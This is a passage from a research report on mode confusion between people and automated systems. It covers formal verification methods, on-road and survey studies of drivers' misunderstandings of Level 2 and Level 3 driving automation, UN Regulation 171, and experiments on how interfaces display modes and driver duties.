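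### The wheelchair and its one user

Bredereke and Lankenau extended Buth's approach to account for the user's senses. In their definition, mode confusion occurs when the safety-relevant behaviour the user perceives is not a *refinement* of the safety-relevant behaviour the user expects to perceive.

A system P refines an expectation S if

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

A trace is a sequence of events that can happen. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform after it. The machine must therefore not do anything the user thinks impossible, or refuse anything the user counts on. For instance, a caller who has dialled a number expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone, and would be surprised by silence or by their own telephone starting to ring.

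The relation runs in one direction only, so a caller who does not know which tone to expect, and is aware of this, is not confused. In Leveson's version and in Degani and Heymann's, the two models must match, so the caller's uncertainty would count as a fault. Bredereke and Lankenau prefer to distinguish ignorance from confusion, although they accept that a user who has to keep many possibilities in mind may lose track of them.

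They tried the definition on Rolland, a powered wheelchair for disabled and elderly people with a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder. The user steers with a joystick, and the computer brakes or steers around obstacles when necessary. The computer's intervention is an indirect mode change, and the designers had already dealt with one of its consequences. A user who does not notice the detour will keep the joystick where it was, which would send the wheelchair in the wrong direction afterwards. So the software interprets an unchanged joystick position relative to the original heading and steers back to it. The user can cross a crowded corridor by pointing the joystick straight ahead and need not know which mode is active.

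The analysis still turned up three problems. Bredereke and Lankenau found one while writing down what the user can see. On a curve, the back of the wheelchair swings outwards and may come close to an obstacle behind the user's head. The computer then intervenes for no reason that the user can see. They proposed a light that stays on while the computer is avoiding an obstacle or steering back.

FDR found the other two problems. In one, the user feels the joystick move at once but feels the wheelchair accelerate a little later, so they can give a second command before noticing any response to the first. Bredereke and Lankenau did not consider this serious at 6 km/h. The other was a mistaken belief that the wheels always return to the straight position when the wheelchair stops. The user can turn the wheels while the wheelchair is stationary, and someone who does not know this may be unable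 to turn sharply enough to get past an obstacle.

FDR then searched about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions and found no further confusion. But the modeled user was always Lankenau, who had driven the wheelchair extensively and read its source code. The researchers removed two of the three problems from the model by correcting his beliefs about the wheels and his own field of view, and they removed the third, the delay, by assuming it was too short to notice. The final proof covers a user who has learned everything the analysis revealed. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge this limit and point out that an expert's model cannot reveal a novice's confusions. For a patient who receives the wheelchair without training, the list of problems found before the researchers corrected the user's beliefs is more useful than the proof.

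### Whose mental model, and does anyone look?

Every method that compares the machine with a user's model depends on having the model that users actually hold. Rushby argued that this matters less than it seems, because in most reported surprises the automation was so badly designed that no plausible model could have represented it accurately. That is a fair point about the autopilot with the missing altitude, but it does not apply to a well-designed device that people misunderstand because of its name or because they once owned a different one.

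Rushby, with Judith Crow and Denis Javaux, proposed building mental models from questionnaires and refining them to find the smallest one that is safe. Two decades later, Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, still described extracting an accurate mental model from a person as a challenge. Training manuals are an easier source, and a reasonable one for pilots, who have to learn them. The manual for a car or a home medical device shows what the manufacturer hoped people would believe, which may differ from what they do believe.

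Andre and Degani's test avoids the difficulty because it assumes a user who understands the machine perfectly. If that user cannot predict from the display what will happen, nobody can do so reliably, and training will not help. The test is therefore a sensible minimum for products that untrained people will use. Passing it means only that the necessary information is somewhere on the display.

People may also fail to look at a mode display. Pilots miss many changes on theirs, yet a formal test does not distinguish a tiny lamp from a large one. Bredereke and Lankenau's model of the senses can represent a missed signal, but only if the analyst already knows which signals people miss. Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson raised a harder objection, that people tend to notice whatever confirms the mode they already believe in, so what they perceive depends on their mistake. Bredereke and Lankenau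 reply that their definition allows for this, and they advise designers to fix perception before verifying the rest. The advice is sound, but following it requires experiments with people.

Simulation can partly address this problem. Wang and Pinto describe models, developed for pilots and extended to drivers, that predict how people divide their attention among the parts of a display. A designer could use one to estimate whether anyone would look at the "engaged" lamp. But a simulation covers only the cases that someone runs, so it lacks the exhaustive search that made model checking attractive. Wang and Pinto also found that formal methods generally offer little support for uncertainty, including about what a person will do.

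Feary (2007), in *Automatic Detection of Interaction Vulnerabilities in an Executable Specification*, ran a small test of whether such checks predict real difficulty. Feary's software counts features much like Leveson's: controls whose effect depends on the mode, behaviour that begins some time after the user arms it, behaviour that begins by itself, controls that sometimes do nothing, and different behaviours with the same indication. Eighteen pilots then used prototypes of a video recorder's remote control and an airliner autopilot. All held at least a private licence and had 200 hours of flying, and none had formal training in human-automation interaction.

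For the remote control, where the pilots were in much the same position as any other viewer, the count predicted task difficulty very well, with a rank correlation of 0.97. For autopilot tasks, the correlation was only 0.53, which could have been due to chance. The count better predicted which questions about the autopilot's next action the pilots would get wrong, with a correlation of 0.95, but that figure is based on only four questions.

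Feary suggests several reasons for the weak result. The software gave every feature the same weight, although some seemed to cause much more trouble than others. It also ignored what the interface looked like, and many pilots lost time searching for a button that would have been obvious on a real control panel. The checks seem to be better at showing where people will misunderstand a system than whether they will manage to use it anyway.

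### Systems without a complete list of states

All the searches so far go through a finite list of states, but many physical systems have no such list because their speeds, positions and voltages vary continuously. Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, choose a display for such systems using the equations that govern how the systems behave. For any set S of displayed quantities, they calculate Γ(S), roughly the number of independent quantities a user could work out from the display and how it changes. The display is sufficient if adding the quantities the task depends on to S does not raise Γ.

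Their example is a robot that moves along a line and must stay above a minimum speed. If the display shows only acceleration, Γ is 1, and adding speed raises it to 2, so the display is insufficient. If it shows only position, Γ is 3 and stays at 3 when speed is added. Position alone therefore passes, but this assumes the user can work out the speed by watching the position change. That is a lot to expect of a non-expert, who would be better off with a display of speed. The method selects the smallest display that passes, but it requires more information for users who trust the automation less. Vinod and colleagues applied it to a standard model of a power grid, where the users are trained operators.

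The method does not need a list of states, but the designer must still know the equations. Designers of a system built on a learned model, such as a neural network, usually have neither a complete list of meaningful states nor equations they could use to predict its behaviour in this way. The system may also respond differently to the same request on two occasions, which violates Degani and colleagues' assumption that the machine is deterministic.

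Bredereke and Lankenau's definition allows for unpredictable machines, but in this setting a design too easily counts as free of mode confusion. A user who believes the system might do anything can never be confused by this definition, because nothing the system does can surprise them, but they can't supervise it either. A useful check would have to require that users can predict some of the system's behavior, as well as that it doesn't surprise them. For a learned model, the designer may not know which predictions are safe to promise.

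Designers can still check any ordinary software that surrounds the model. For example, an AI agent has a short list of permission modes, so a designer can draw the transitions between them and test whether any two look alike on the screen. This would show whether users can tell which actions the agent may take without asking, but it would not show which of those actions the agent will choose.

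## What do drivers misunderstand about the mode their car is in?

Drivers confuse the modes of a car that offers manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3, even though it has far fewer modes than an airliner. This is because Level 2 and Level 3 differ mainly in what the driver has to do. In both, the car steers, holds its speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, and the steering wheel, the pedals and the road look the same. But the driver may read a message on the way only at Level 3.

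A driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 may face no consequences until the car meets a situation it can't handle. A car at Level 3 should then ask the driver to take over, but one at Level 2 may give no warning.

In a 2018 survey by Seppelt and colleagues, drivers could tell driver assistance from full automation but had difficulty with the SAE levels in between (cited in Novakazi, 2025, *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*).

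### Sixteen drivers and a hidden one

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) observed 16 people driving a modified Volvo XC90 on a public highway in Gothenburg. The drivers operated the manual and Level 2 modes themselves. In Level 3, a researcher hidden in the back seat drove the car and another controlled the display.

The drivers were between 23 and 70 years old, and none worked in the car industry. They were not experts on this car, but they all commuted by car every day and already used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead. Before setting off, they heard an explanation of both systems, much as a buyer might when collecting a new car.

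| Mode | What the car does | What the driver has to do | How the driver or car ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Leaves steering and speed to the driver | Drive | Driver switches on Level 2, or accepts Level 3 when the car offers it |
| Level 2 | Controls speed and distance, and steers within the lane | Watch the road and keep hands on the wheel | Driver presses the Level 2 button, brakes, or presses the accelerator for a long time |
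| Level 3 | Drives by itself on certain stretches | Take over when asked | Car issues a take-over request, or driver holds down two buttons |

Level 2 also had a reduced form, in which the car kept controlling the speed but stopped steering because it could not detect the lane markings. Each driver drove for about 45 minutes, including roughly 16 minutes on stretches where Level 3 was available, and received eight take-over requests. Kim and colleagues filmed the drivers, asked them to think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards.

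| What the driver did | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was not available | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Was unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

The drivers who switched Level 2 off by accident had braked or pressed the accelerator for too long. They noticed some time later from the display, but didn't know what they had done. One guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." Until drivers notice, they may believe the car is steering and controlling its speed when it is doing neither. In an earlier on-road study by Wilson and colleagues, drivers often discovered such changes from the car's speed, such as when it failed to slow down. They missed one accidental deactivation even though the car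 signalled it with a sound. Pilots also tend to discover a wrong mode from what the aircraft does.

The accelerator is particularly easy to misunderstand because its effect on the automation varies between cars. In Degani's car, pressing it overrode the cruise control only until the car slowed to its stored speed. In the Volvo, pressing it for long enough cancelled Level 2. A driver who has learned one of these rules will misjudge whether the automation resumes in a car that follows the other.

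Drivers could start Level 3 only when the car offered it, but some repeatedly pressed its buttons without an offer. The car did not tell them why nothing had happened. The paper gives the number of these drivers as four in its text and 15 in its table. Four seems more likely, because a second analysis of these drives found only five people who made errors of this general kind. The attempts did no harm in themselves, but they could become dangerous if a driver assumed that Level 3 had started and let go of the wheel.

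The positions of the drivers' hands are harder to interpret. In nine of the 11 cases at Level 2, drivers let go of the wheel, and in the other two their hands hovered next to it, as if they were testing the car. Those who let go may have thought they were in Level 3, misunderstood what Level 2 required, or grown used to letting go after a few minutes in Level 3. At Level 3, drivers are free to keep their hands on the wheel, so doing so is not an error. It may come from confusion, habit or distrust. One of the three drivers who did it was clearly confused, and said they were trying to work out the difference between the two systems.

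After Level 3 ended, the car always returned to manual driving. Three drivers were unsure which mode they were in, and two of them had expected Level 2 to come back. This belief is more dangerous because a driver who thinks Level 2 is on may not steer even though the car is in manual. Restoring the previous mode would have suited these two, but all drivers would then have had to remember which mode they were using before Level 3. Always returning to manual avoids this, and a later survey by Kim and others found that drivers generally preferred it.

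The 16 drivers each received eight take-over requests, so this confusion could have occurred up to 128 times. All three cases followed a driver's first request, so drivers seem to have learned the rule quickly, though some may have been unsure without saying so.

### A second analysis of the same drives

The same three researchers published another paper about these drivers, *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025). They report the same month, city, car, number of participants and mean age as in the first paper, and say that they build directly on its findings. Both papers are therefore based on one small experiment, and the second does not independently confirm the first.

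The second paper is about why the errors happened. The researchers compared the video of each error with what the driver said at the time and in the later interview, then assigned the error one main cause. They counted 64 errors and sorted them into errors of commission (such as trying to start Level 3 in the wrong place), errors of omission (such as failing to follow a prompt from the car), and mode confusion that showed in a driver's words or actions.

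| Main cause, according to the researchers | Commission | Mode confusion | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver misunderstood what each system was for | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| Driver relied on experience with other cars | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Driver had expectations from the media and similar sources | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver trusted the car to cope in unsuitable places | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total errors | 37 | 25 | 2 |
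| Drivers who made them | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The two omissions are the clearest mode errors in either paper. When the car issued a take-over request in Level 3, two drivers put their hands back on the wheel but did not press the buttons that would return control to them. They thought the car was warning them that their hands were off the wheel. At Level 2, putting their hands back would have been the right response to such a warning. The mistake depended partly on the experiment's safety rule that drivers could leave Level 3 only by pressing the buttons, not by steering or braking.

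Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers' preconceptions were a major cause of the errors. The table supports this best for errors of commission, though only five people made all 37 of them. Mode confusion came almost entirely from failing to understand how Level 2 differed from Level 3. Preconceptions may have contributed to that misunderstanding, but so may a hurried explanation or two systems that feel alike.

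The researchers' other argument is that the errors appeared with both displays they tested. Display A had caused misunderstandings in an earlier study, and they designed display B to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. Every driver used both, one in each direction. The published counts add up to 31 errors with display A and 33 with display B, so the redesign did not reduce the total.

The two papers disagree about how much the display mattered. Kim and colleagues counted 16 attempts to start Level 3 in the wrong place with display A and three with display B. They did not attribute this difference to the display, because both versions gave similar information about when Level 3 was available and they found no sign in the interviews that one was clearer. They also counted four cases of hands-off driving at Level 2 with display A and seven with display B. They thought the display might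 have contributed to this difference, since display A showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel and display B showed only a small icon. With so few drivers, one person repeating a mistake could produce either difference.

The failure of one redesign, which each person used for about 20 minutes, also can't show that better displays won't help, but it makes it less likely that a display alone can solve the problem. Kim and colleagues attribute the confusion more to the car than to drivers' preconceptions, arguing that several modes in one vehicle are hard to tell apart however they are displayed. A 2018 study they cite, by Feldhütter and colleagues, supports this. Drivers who alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 made more mode errors than drivers did when only Level 2 was available.

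### Owners who do not know what their car has

The Gothenburg drivers at least knew which systems the car had, because someone had just told them. Many owners don't know this about their own cars. *Do I have it?*, by Mohammad, Kim and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (2026), reports a survey of 1,487 American drivers who owned or leased a car from 2021 or later. All the cars were models that, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue, came with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Yet 17.1% of the drivers said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping assistance.

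Drivers misjudged lane keeping more often than adaptive cruise control, but they were also more confident in their answers about it. About 78% were very or fully confident about lane keeping, compared with 73% for adaptive cruise control. The estimated share of correct answers about lane keeping was higher among owners of newer cars, rising from about 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models.

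These figures may understate the problem. Because every car in the survey had both systems, anyone who guessed "yes" was counted as correct, and the survey could not detect the more dangerous mistake of believing a car has a system it lacks. The participants also belonged to an online panel, and Mohammad and colleagues suspect that such people know more about technology than the average owner. However, the catalogue may have been wrong about some cars, which would make a few correct owners look mistaken.

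An owner who doesn't know the car has lane keeping can't know which mode it is in. If the steering wheel moves by itself, they have no mental model to explain it. They are also unlikely to look for the right symbol on the dashboard.

Other drivers are aware that they don't know whether they use a feature. *I don't know if I use it* (Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2026) draws on an earlier survey of 838 licensed drivers. About 6% had answered "I don't know if I use it" for adaptive cruise control, about 4% for lane keeping, and about 3% for a warning that sounds when the car leaves its lane. People who drove less than 5,000 kilometres a year, were under 30 or did not own a car gave this answer more often. Nearly 12% of those without their own car were unsure about adaptive cruise control, compared with 6% of owners.

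These percentages come from small groups, and only 12 people without a car gave that answer. But the pattern makes sense, because people who rarely drive, or who drive borrowed or rented cars, have few chances to learn what the systems do. They may need the most help from the car itself, since no salesperson will have explained the systems to them.

### Where the beliefs come from

Some of these misunderstandings come from drivers' experience with earlier cars. All 16 Gothenburg drivers owned a car with adaptive cruise control, and some treated the new systems as if they were no different. One said the Level 2 system worked "like any other car". Adaptive cruise control usually starts whenever the driver presses the button, so drivers who are used to it might expect Level 3 to do the same. Because the study included no drivers new to adaptive cruise control, it can't show whether they would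 have made fewer mistakes or just different ones.

Drivers also get ideas about automation from the media. One had read about Level 3 and thought it worked well in the city, although the researchers had just explained that it was only for certain highways. Novakazi and colleagues cite Dixon (2020), who argues that manufacturers, advertising and the press exaggerate what partly automated cars can do. Drivers in the interviews remembered such stories, but their answers aren't enough to separate the effect of an advertisement from that of a magazine article or a friend's enthusiasm.

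A product's name may mislead people in a similar way. An experiment by Singer and colleagues (2024), cited in the same paper, found that branding and training materials affected what drivers expected from a Level 2 system. In the American survey, drivers who were right about their car's equipment but unsure of their answer were especially likely to say that the naming was confusing. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that names such as "Smart Cruise" and "Intelligent Cruise" make it hard to tell adaptive cruise control from the older kind. That is plausible, but the survey answers don't show that the names changed how anyone drove.

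Some beliefs come from the law, or from what drivers think the law is. Several of the Gothenburg drivers considered themselves fully responsible even at Level 3. Novakazi and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding of the system's purpose, but a driver may understand that Level 3 permits looking away and still keep watch for fear of being blamed for a crash.

Many drivers never learn the correct rules from the manual. Novakazi reports that drivers find the relevant parts too technical and abstract, and hard to put into practice, so they make little use of them. Mohammad and colleagues report that any training dealers offer is usually brief, but in their survey, drivers who were both confident and correct about their equipment often said that a dealer had explained it. Even more of them said that they had used the system, but we can learn little from this about how to teach people, because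 someone who has used lane keeping almost certainly knows that their car has it.

Most drivers learn by trial and error. This works when the car responds clearly, as it did after the first take-over request in Gothenburg, but it works badly when the car rejects a command without showing why. The drivers who kept pressing the Level 3 buttons learned nothing from their failed attempts. Misunderstandings do not necessarily go away with time, either. Novakazi and colleagues describe an earlier study that followed drivers of newly bought cars for seven months and found that their first impressions continued to shape how they understood and used the systems.

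Training seems to work better than experience alone. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode-related errors than untrained ones. But the Gothenburg drivers received written information by email and a detailed briefing in the car, which is more than many buyers get, and half of them still showed some mode confusion within the hour. Explaining the modes once, before the driver has used them, is evidently not enough. Training can also go out of date when a software update changes the car's behaviour, so some critics doubt it can solve the problem for existing owners.

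### Confusion or deliberate misuse?

A driver who takes both hands off the wheel at Level 2 may not know that this is against the rules, or may know and do it anyway. Only the driver who doesn't know is confused about the mode. A clearer display could help that driver, but would do little for one who knows the rule and ignores it.

The research literature does not always distinguish confusion from misuse. Novakazi and colleagues use "misuse" for errors that came from mistaken beliefs, which this report would call confusion. They did not count drivers' deliberate tests of the car, such as accelerating to see whether they could override it, and regarded these as part of learning. The 64 errors they counted are therefore evidence of misunderstanding, and provide very little evidence of how often people break rules they understand.

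The study was also poorly suited to catching deliberate misuse, because a researcher sat in the passenger seat, two more sat in the back, and a camera filmed the steering wheel. Drivers who would answer messages at Level 2 when alone might well not do so while being watched. The two cases of hovering hands came nearest to deliberate rule-breaking, but they look more like curiosity.

Many cases fall somewhere between confusion and misuse. One driver thought the car could be used almost anywhere "as long as you trust the car". That driver had heard the limits of Level 3 but had either forgotten or not believed them. A driver who has learned that the car nearly always copes may also come to treat the duty to supervise as a formality, while still knowing the rule.

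The investigation of a fatal crash in May 2016 shows how hard it can be to tell these apart afterwards. A Tesla Model S crashed while in Autopilot, a Level 2 mode. In Novakazi's account of the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2017 report, the car neither warned the driver of the collision nor slowed down, and the driver did not try to intervene. The driver had been distracted from the road for a long time, which the report described as "inattention due to overreliance".

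The driver may have overrelied on Autopilot because he believed it could handle the road without supervision, which would be mode confusion even if he knew it was on. Or he may have known that he should be watching and taken the risk. Data from the car can show which mode was active and whether he touched the controls, but not what he believed. Novakazi argues that investigators should treat human error as the beginning of an explanation rather than the end. This seems right here, since "overreliance" describes what the driver did but not why.

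A driver's confidence may indicate what kind of risk is involved. Mohammad and colleagues cite research by Lenneman and colleagues (2020) on people learning to use driver assistance. Those who were misinformed but confident made more lapses and errors on the road, while those who knew little, and usually lacked confidence, drove more riskily in general. Correcting false beliefs should therefore reduce some errors, but some risky drivers have no strong beliefs about the system to correct.

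### What a Level 2 car has to tell its driver

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), addresses both problems. It sets minimum safety requirements that a vehicle with a Level 2 system must meet to gain approval. Manufacturers must take steps to ensure mode awareness, prevent overreliance and guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Under the regulation, a system is either off or on. When on, it is "active" if it is assisting the driver and in "stand-by" if it is not. Stand-by is "passive" when nothing prevents the system from becoming active, and "inactive" when something does, such as the car being outside the conditions its maker designed the system for. It would help drivers to know which kind of stand-by the system is in, because that determines whether the car may be about to start steering.

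Several of the rules say what the car must communicate, and when:

| Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| The system detects that it is approaching a limit | Inform the driver early enough |
| The system detects that it has passed a limit | Go into stand-by and notify the driver immediately |
| At its limits, the system lets the car begin to drift over a lane marking | Give a visual warning, plus a sound or a vibration |
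| One feature fails while others still work | Show clearly which features remain or which are missing |
| The driver tries to switch on a feature that has failed | Say that it has failed and is unavailable |
| The system wants the driver to confirm a manoeuvre | Show a specific visual signal |

The car must also display the speed limit it has detected at all times. The rule about failed features would help drivers who press buttons without learning why nothing happens, as drivers did in Gothenburg, but only when a feature has failed. The Gothenburg car had not failed. It was on a stretch of road where the feature was unavailable.

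Another rule says that when a driver switches the system off, the car must not automatically switch to any other system that continuously controls its steering or speed, so the driver controls both. The regulation also requires an interface that does not cause mode confusion with the car's other systems. This is a sensible aim for a car that also offers Level 3, although the Gothenburg results suggest it will be hard to achieve.

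A Level 2 system may reach a limit without warning the driver, because it can't warn about limits it hasn't detected. The regulation requires the system only to "aim to" detect its limits, and manufacturers may leave some undetected if they can convince the approval authority that this is safe. A driver who takes the absence of a warning to mean that all is well has therefore misunderstood Level 2, even if every warning works as the regulation requires.

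For this reason the regulation also relies on monitoring the driver. The car has to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver doesn't respond to warnings, the car must stop. This works against both confusion and deliberate misuse, because it doesn't depend on why the driver stopped paying attention. But UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring can't detect a driver who is thinking about something else. It also wouldn't detect a driver who is sitting correctly but wrongly believes that the car will alert them whenever they need to take over.

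The regulation requires manufacturers to provide educational material for drivers, but neither the regulation nor the authorities can guarantee that anyone will read or understand it. According to the regulation's introduction, advertising should not use terms that national authorities have judged misleading.

The rules are still changing. The United Nations (2025) circulated a notice about amendments to the regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a further proposal from April 2026 that would allow Level 2 cars to stop prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on highway-like roads, at speeds of up to 130 km/h. In the Gothenburg car, the most visible difference between what drivers had to do in Level 2 and Level 3 was whether they had to keep their hands on the wheel. If both levels allow hands-free driving, drivers will have to remember that they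 must watch the road in Level 2, though the car could still monitor their eyes.

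## What should an interface show about mode, status and the user's task?

The redesigned display in the Gothenburg car did not reduce drivers' errors, although its designers meant it to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. Designers may be poor judges of what is clear, so it helps to look at experiments in which people used, or at least saw, different displays of the same modes.

Most interfaces show the mode as a word on a screen. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 papers and found that this was the most common approach in cars and aircraft. But designers do not agree on the words. Cars have modes called "assist" and "auto", while robots have "inspection", "supervised" and "supervisory". Many interfaces add icons, flashing lights, sounds or vibration. The reviewers thought existing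 displays were often too simple and sometimes outdated, but hard to extend without overloading the user.

### Modes that end when the user lets go

An interface doesn't need to display a mode that designers have removed, but they can rarely remove every mode. The computer scientist Larry Tesler argued in 1981 for doing away with modes altogether, but Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback*, point out that even "modeless" computers have them. On the Apple Macintosh of the time, for example, typing usually did very little when no file was selected, but could rename a file when one was. Designers can make some of the remaining modes last only while the user holds down a control.

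Sellen and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of vi, a text editor with separate modes for typing text and for moving around the document. Twelve expert vi users and 12 people who had never used vi had to type a word after every capitalized word in a document. Every few seconds another computer beeped, and they had to turn to it and click on a number, which made it easy to forget which mode the editor was in.

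In some trials, people pressed one key to start typing text and another to stop. In others, they held down a foot pedal while typing. With each method, the screen either stayed white or turned dark pink while the editor was in text mode.

The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors for experts and novices, but the pedal had the larger effect. It accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the number of errors, depending on how strictly the researchers counted them, while the screen colour accounted for 4% to 5%. People also resumed editing sooner after an interruption when they had the pedal, but the pink screen made no difference to this delay. Sellen and colleagues interpret the delay as partly the time people needed to work out which mode they were in. The pink screen was redundant for experts who already had the pedal, but novices still benefited from it, and the researchers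 often saw them check the screen deliberately after an interruption.

A visual mode display can hardly be more conspicuous than a whole screen that changes colour. If that helped less than a pedal, a small icon in the corner is unlikely to do better.

The pedal might have worked only because it left the hands free for typing. A second experiment, with 15 experts, therefore added a pedal that people pressed once to enter text mode and again to leave it. They made more errors with this pedal than with the one they held down and, by the stricter count, no fewer than with the keys. So the advantage came from holding the pedal, not from using a foot. Eleven of the 15 also liked the held pedal best. Its small drawback was that people sometimes mistimed their foot and finger movements slightly, which happened 18 times with the held pedal and twice with the other.

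The timing of the feedback may matter too. The keystroke sounds in Andrew Monk's experiment played only after the user pressed a key, when the mistake might already have happened. Someone holding down a pedal can feel which mode the editor is in before typing anything.

Many lawnmowers use the same principle, with a bar the user must hold to keep the blade turning. Held modes suit brief or dangerous actions. They suit automation less well, because people switch it on to free their hands and attention. A cruise control that worked only while the driver held down a button would be little better than an accelerator. Holding a control also can't prevent a machine from changing mode by itself. For most automated systems, the designer still has to decide what to display.

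### Stating what the user has to do

Mode displays usually name the system that is on, and users have to work out what that means for them. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) tested whether drivers understand more when the display also states their role. The 37 participants were the researchers' colleagues at Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, all from outside its automotive engineering division. Fewer than 22% often used driver assistance.

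Everyone first read a general explanation of what drivers must do at different levels of automation. They then watched short videos of a dashboard switching on seven systems, from adaptive cruise control to remote driving. The icons and colours were the same for everyone, but one group saw names modelled on real product names. The other group saw descriptive names and, for five of the seven systems, a short reminder after the system came on. In English, the versions for Levels 2 to 4 were:

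| System | Product-style name | Descriptive name | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Premium Cruise | Assisted Mode | Please supervise and correct |
| Level 2, hands off the wheel | Pilot Cruise | Assisted Mode hands-off | Please supervise and correct |
| Level 3 | Ultimate Pilot | Automated Mode | You may disengage, remain available for takeover |
| Level 4 | AI Drive | Autonomous Mode | You may fully disengage from traffic |

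At Level 4, the car needs no human to take over within the conditions its maker designed it for.

People who saw the descriptive names and reminders identified their own role correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% in the other group. They were also right more often about who was responsible for the driving (68% against 53%) and how they could behave (68% against 51%). The advantage was especially large for the hands-off Level 2 system. Czupi and Shi suggest that people find it counterintuitive to be responsible for driving while their hands are off the wheel. The improvement is encouraging because regulators may soon allow more hands-free driving at Level 2.

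Six of the 19 people given descriptive system names correctly ranked them by level of automation, while none of the 18 given product-style names did. The first group was also better at ordering the icons, although both groups had seen the same ones. Perhaps people who understood their role could make more sense of the icons.

The experiment changed the names and added the reminders at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. More than half of the people who saw the reminders said they had relied on them. The product-style names were also at a disadvantage because they were in English and the participants were German, although German carmakers often use English names too. The participants watched a video instead of driving and answered questions straight afterwards, so the results show whether they understood the messages, but not whether they would have noticed them in traffic.

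The participants also had to say which of six activities, such as taking a nap or watching a film, each system allowed. The group with reminders was right 53% of the time and the group without them 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is disappointing, because a driver with a phone within reach most wants to know which activities are allowed. The reminders may have been too abstract, since "You may disengage" does not make clear whether a driver may sleep.

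Czupi and Shi describe an earlier comparison by Tinga and colleagues that supports this. A display of how reliably the automation was working was the easiest to understand and use, but people understood more clearly which activities were permitted when the display showed required and allowed tasks. A message such as "You may read, but stay awake" might therefore work better at Level 3, though it would need testing.

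### What stays on the screen and what announces a change

Users need to see the current mode whenever they look, and they need a signal that attracts their attention when it changes. Such a signal soon becomes irritating if it stays on, but a quiet one is easy to miss. Czupi and Shi's reminders, for example, appeared only when a system came on, so a driver who was looking elsewhere would have missed them.

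Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding of driving control*, showed versions of a Level 2 dashboard to 1,080 people who had experience with such cars. The 45 versions differed in how they showed adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and the requirement to keep hands on the wheel. The respondents then answered questions about who was controlling the speed and the steering, and whether they had to hold the wheel.

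The indicators for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping made no significant difference to people's understanding of who controlled what. Their answers varied widely whichever indicator they saw. The display of the hands-on requirement did make a difference:

| What the dashboard showed about hands | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% |
| Picture of hands on the wheel | 87.8% |
| Picture and the words "Keep hands on steering wheel" | 94.4% |

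Most people answered correctly even without a reminder, but with one, the share of wrong answers fell from 17.5% to 5.6%, or by about two-thirds.

These results partly answer the objection about clutter. Adding five words to the picture improved understanding, while changing the indicators for the automation's functions had no measurable effect. A designer with limited space would do better to state the driver's duty than to refine the lane-keeping symbol. The display still needs that symbol, though, so that the driver can check whether lane keeping is on.

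The survey can't show whether drivers would keep reading those five words after seeing them every day for a month. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues reviewed 103 papers and found only one long-term study of mode awareness in everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

Designers have also tried showing the mode with light, which people can notice without reading anything. In one simulator experiment, 32 people, most of them students or former students, drove a roughly 15-minute route three times. The car switched between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. Icons on a central display always showed the mode, and a sound marked each change. On two of the three drives, coloured lights on the steering wheel, below the windscreen and in the footwell also showed the mode. They were white for manual driving, blue for Level 2 and cyan for Level 3. On one of those two drives, the lights also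 blinked three times at each change.

The researchers tested whether drivers understood what they were allowed to do by sending them riddles on a tablet when they should have been driving or supervising. At Level 2, drivers answered 22 of the 96 riddles: ten on the drives with icons only, seven with blinking lights and five with steady lights. These numbers are too small to show that the lights helped, and the lights made no significant difference to workload or trust.

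Many of these answers were deliberate misuse rather than confusion, so better lights might not have prevented them. Most of the drivers who replied to a riddle said they had known they weren't supposed to, but felt confident enough to do it.

The experiment is more useful for deciding where to put a light. When asked what they had noticed, 23 people mentioned the steering wheel lights and 21 the strip below the windscreen, but only four mentioned the footwell. Drivers found the wheel light more irritating than the one below the windscreen. The researchers therefore suggest a permanent light below the windscreen and a brief one on the wheel when a change is available or requested. This seems sensible, although they did not test the two together.

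Blinking added nothing useful. Only ten people were sure they had noticed a difference between the blinking and steady lights, and drivers clearly preferred the steady ones. Seven people found it hard to tell what blue and cyan stood for, and those colours separated Level 2 from Level 3, the distinction that drivers most need to get right. A light can show that something has changed, but most people need words beside it to explain what changed.

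### What the automation is controlling, and what it will do next

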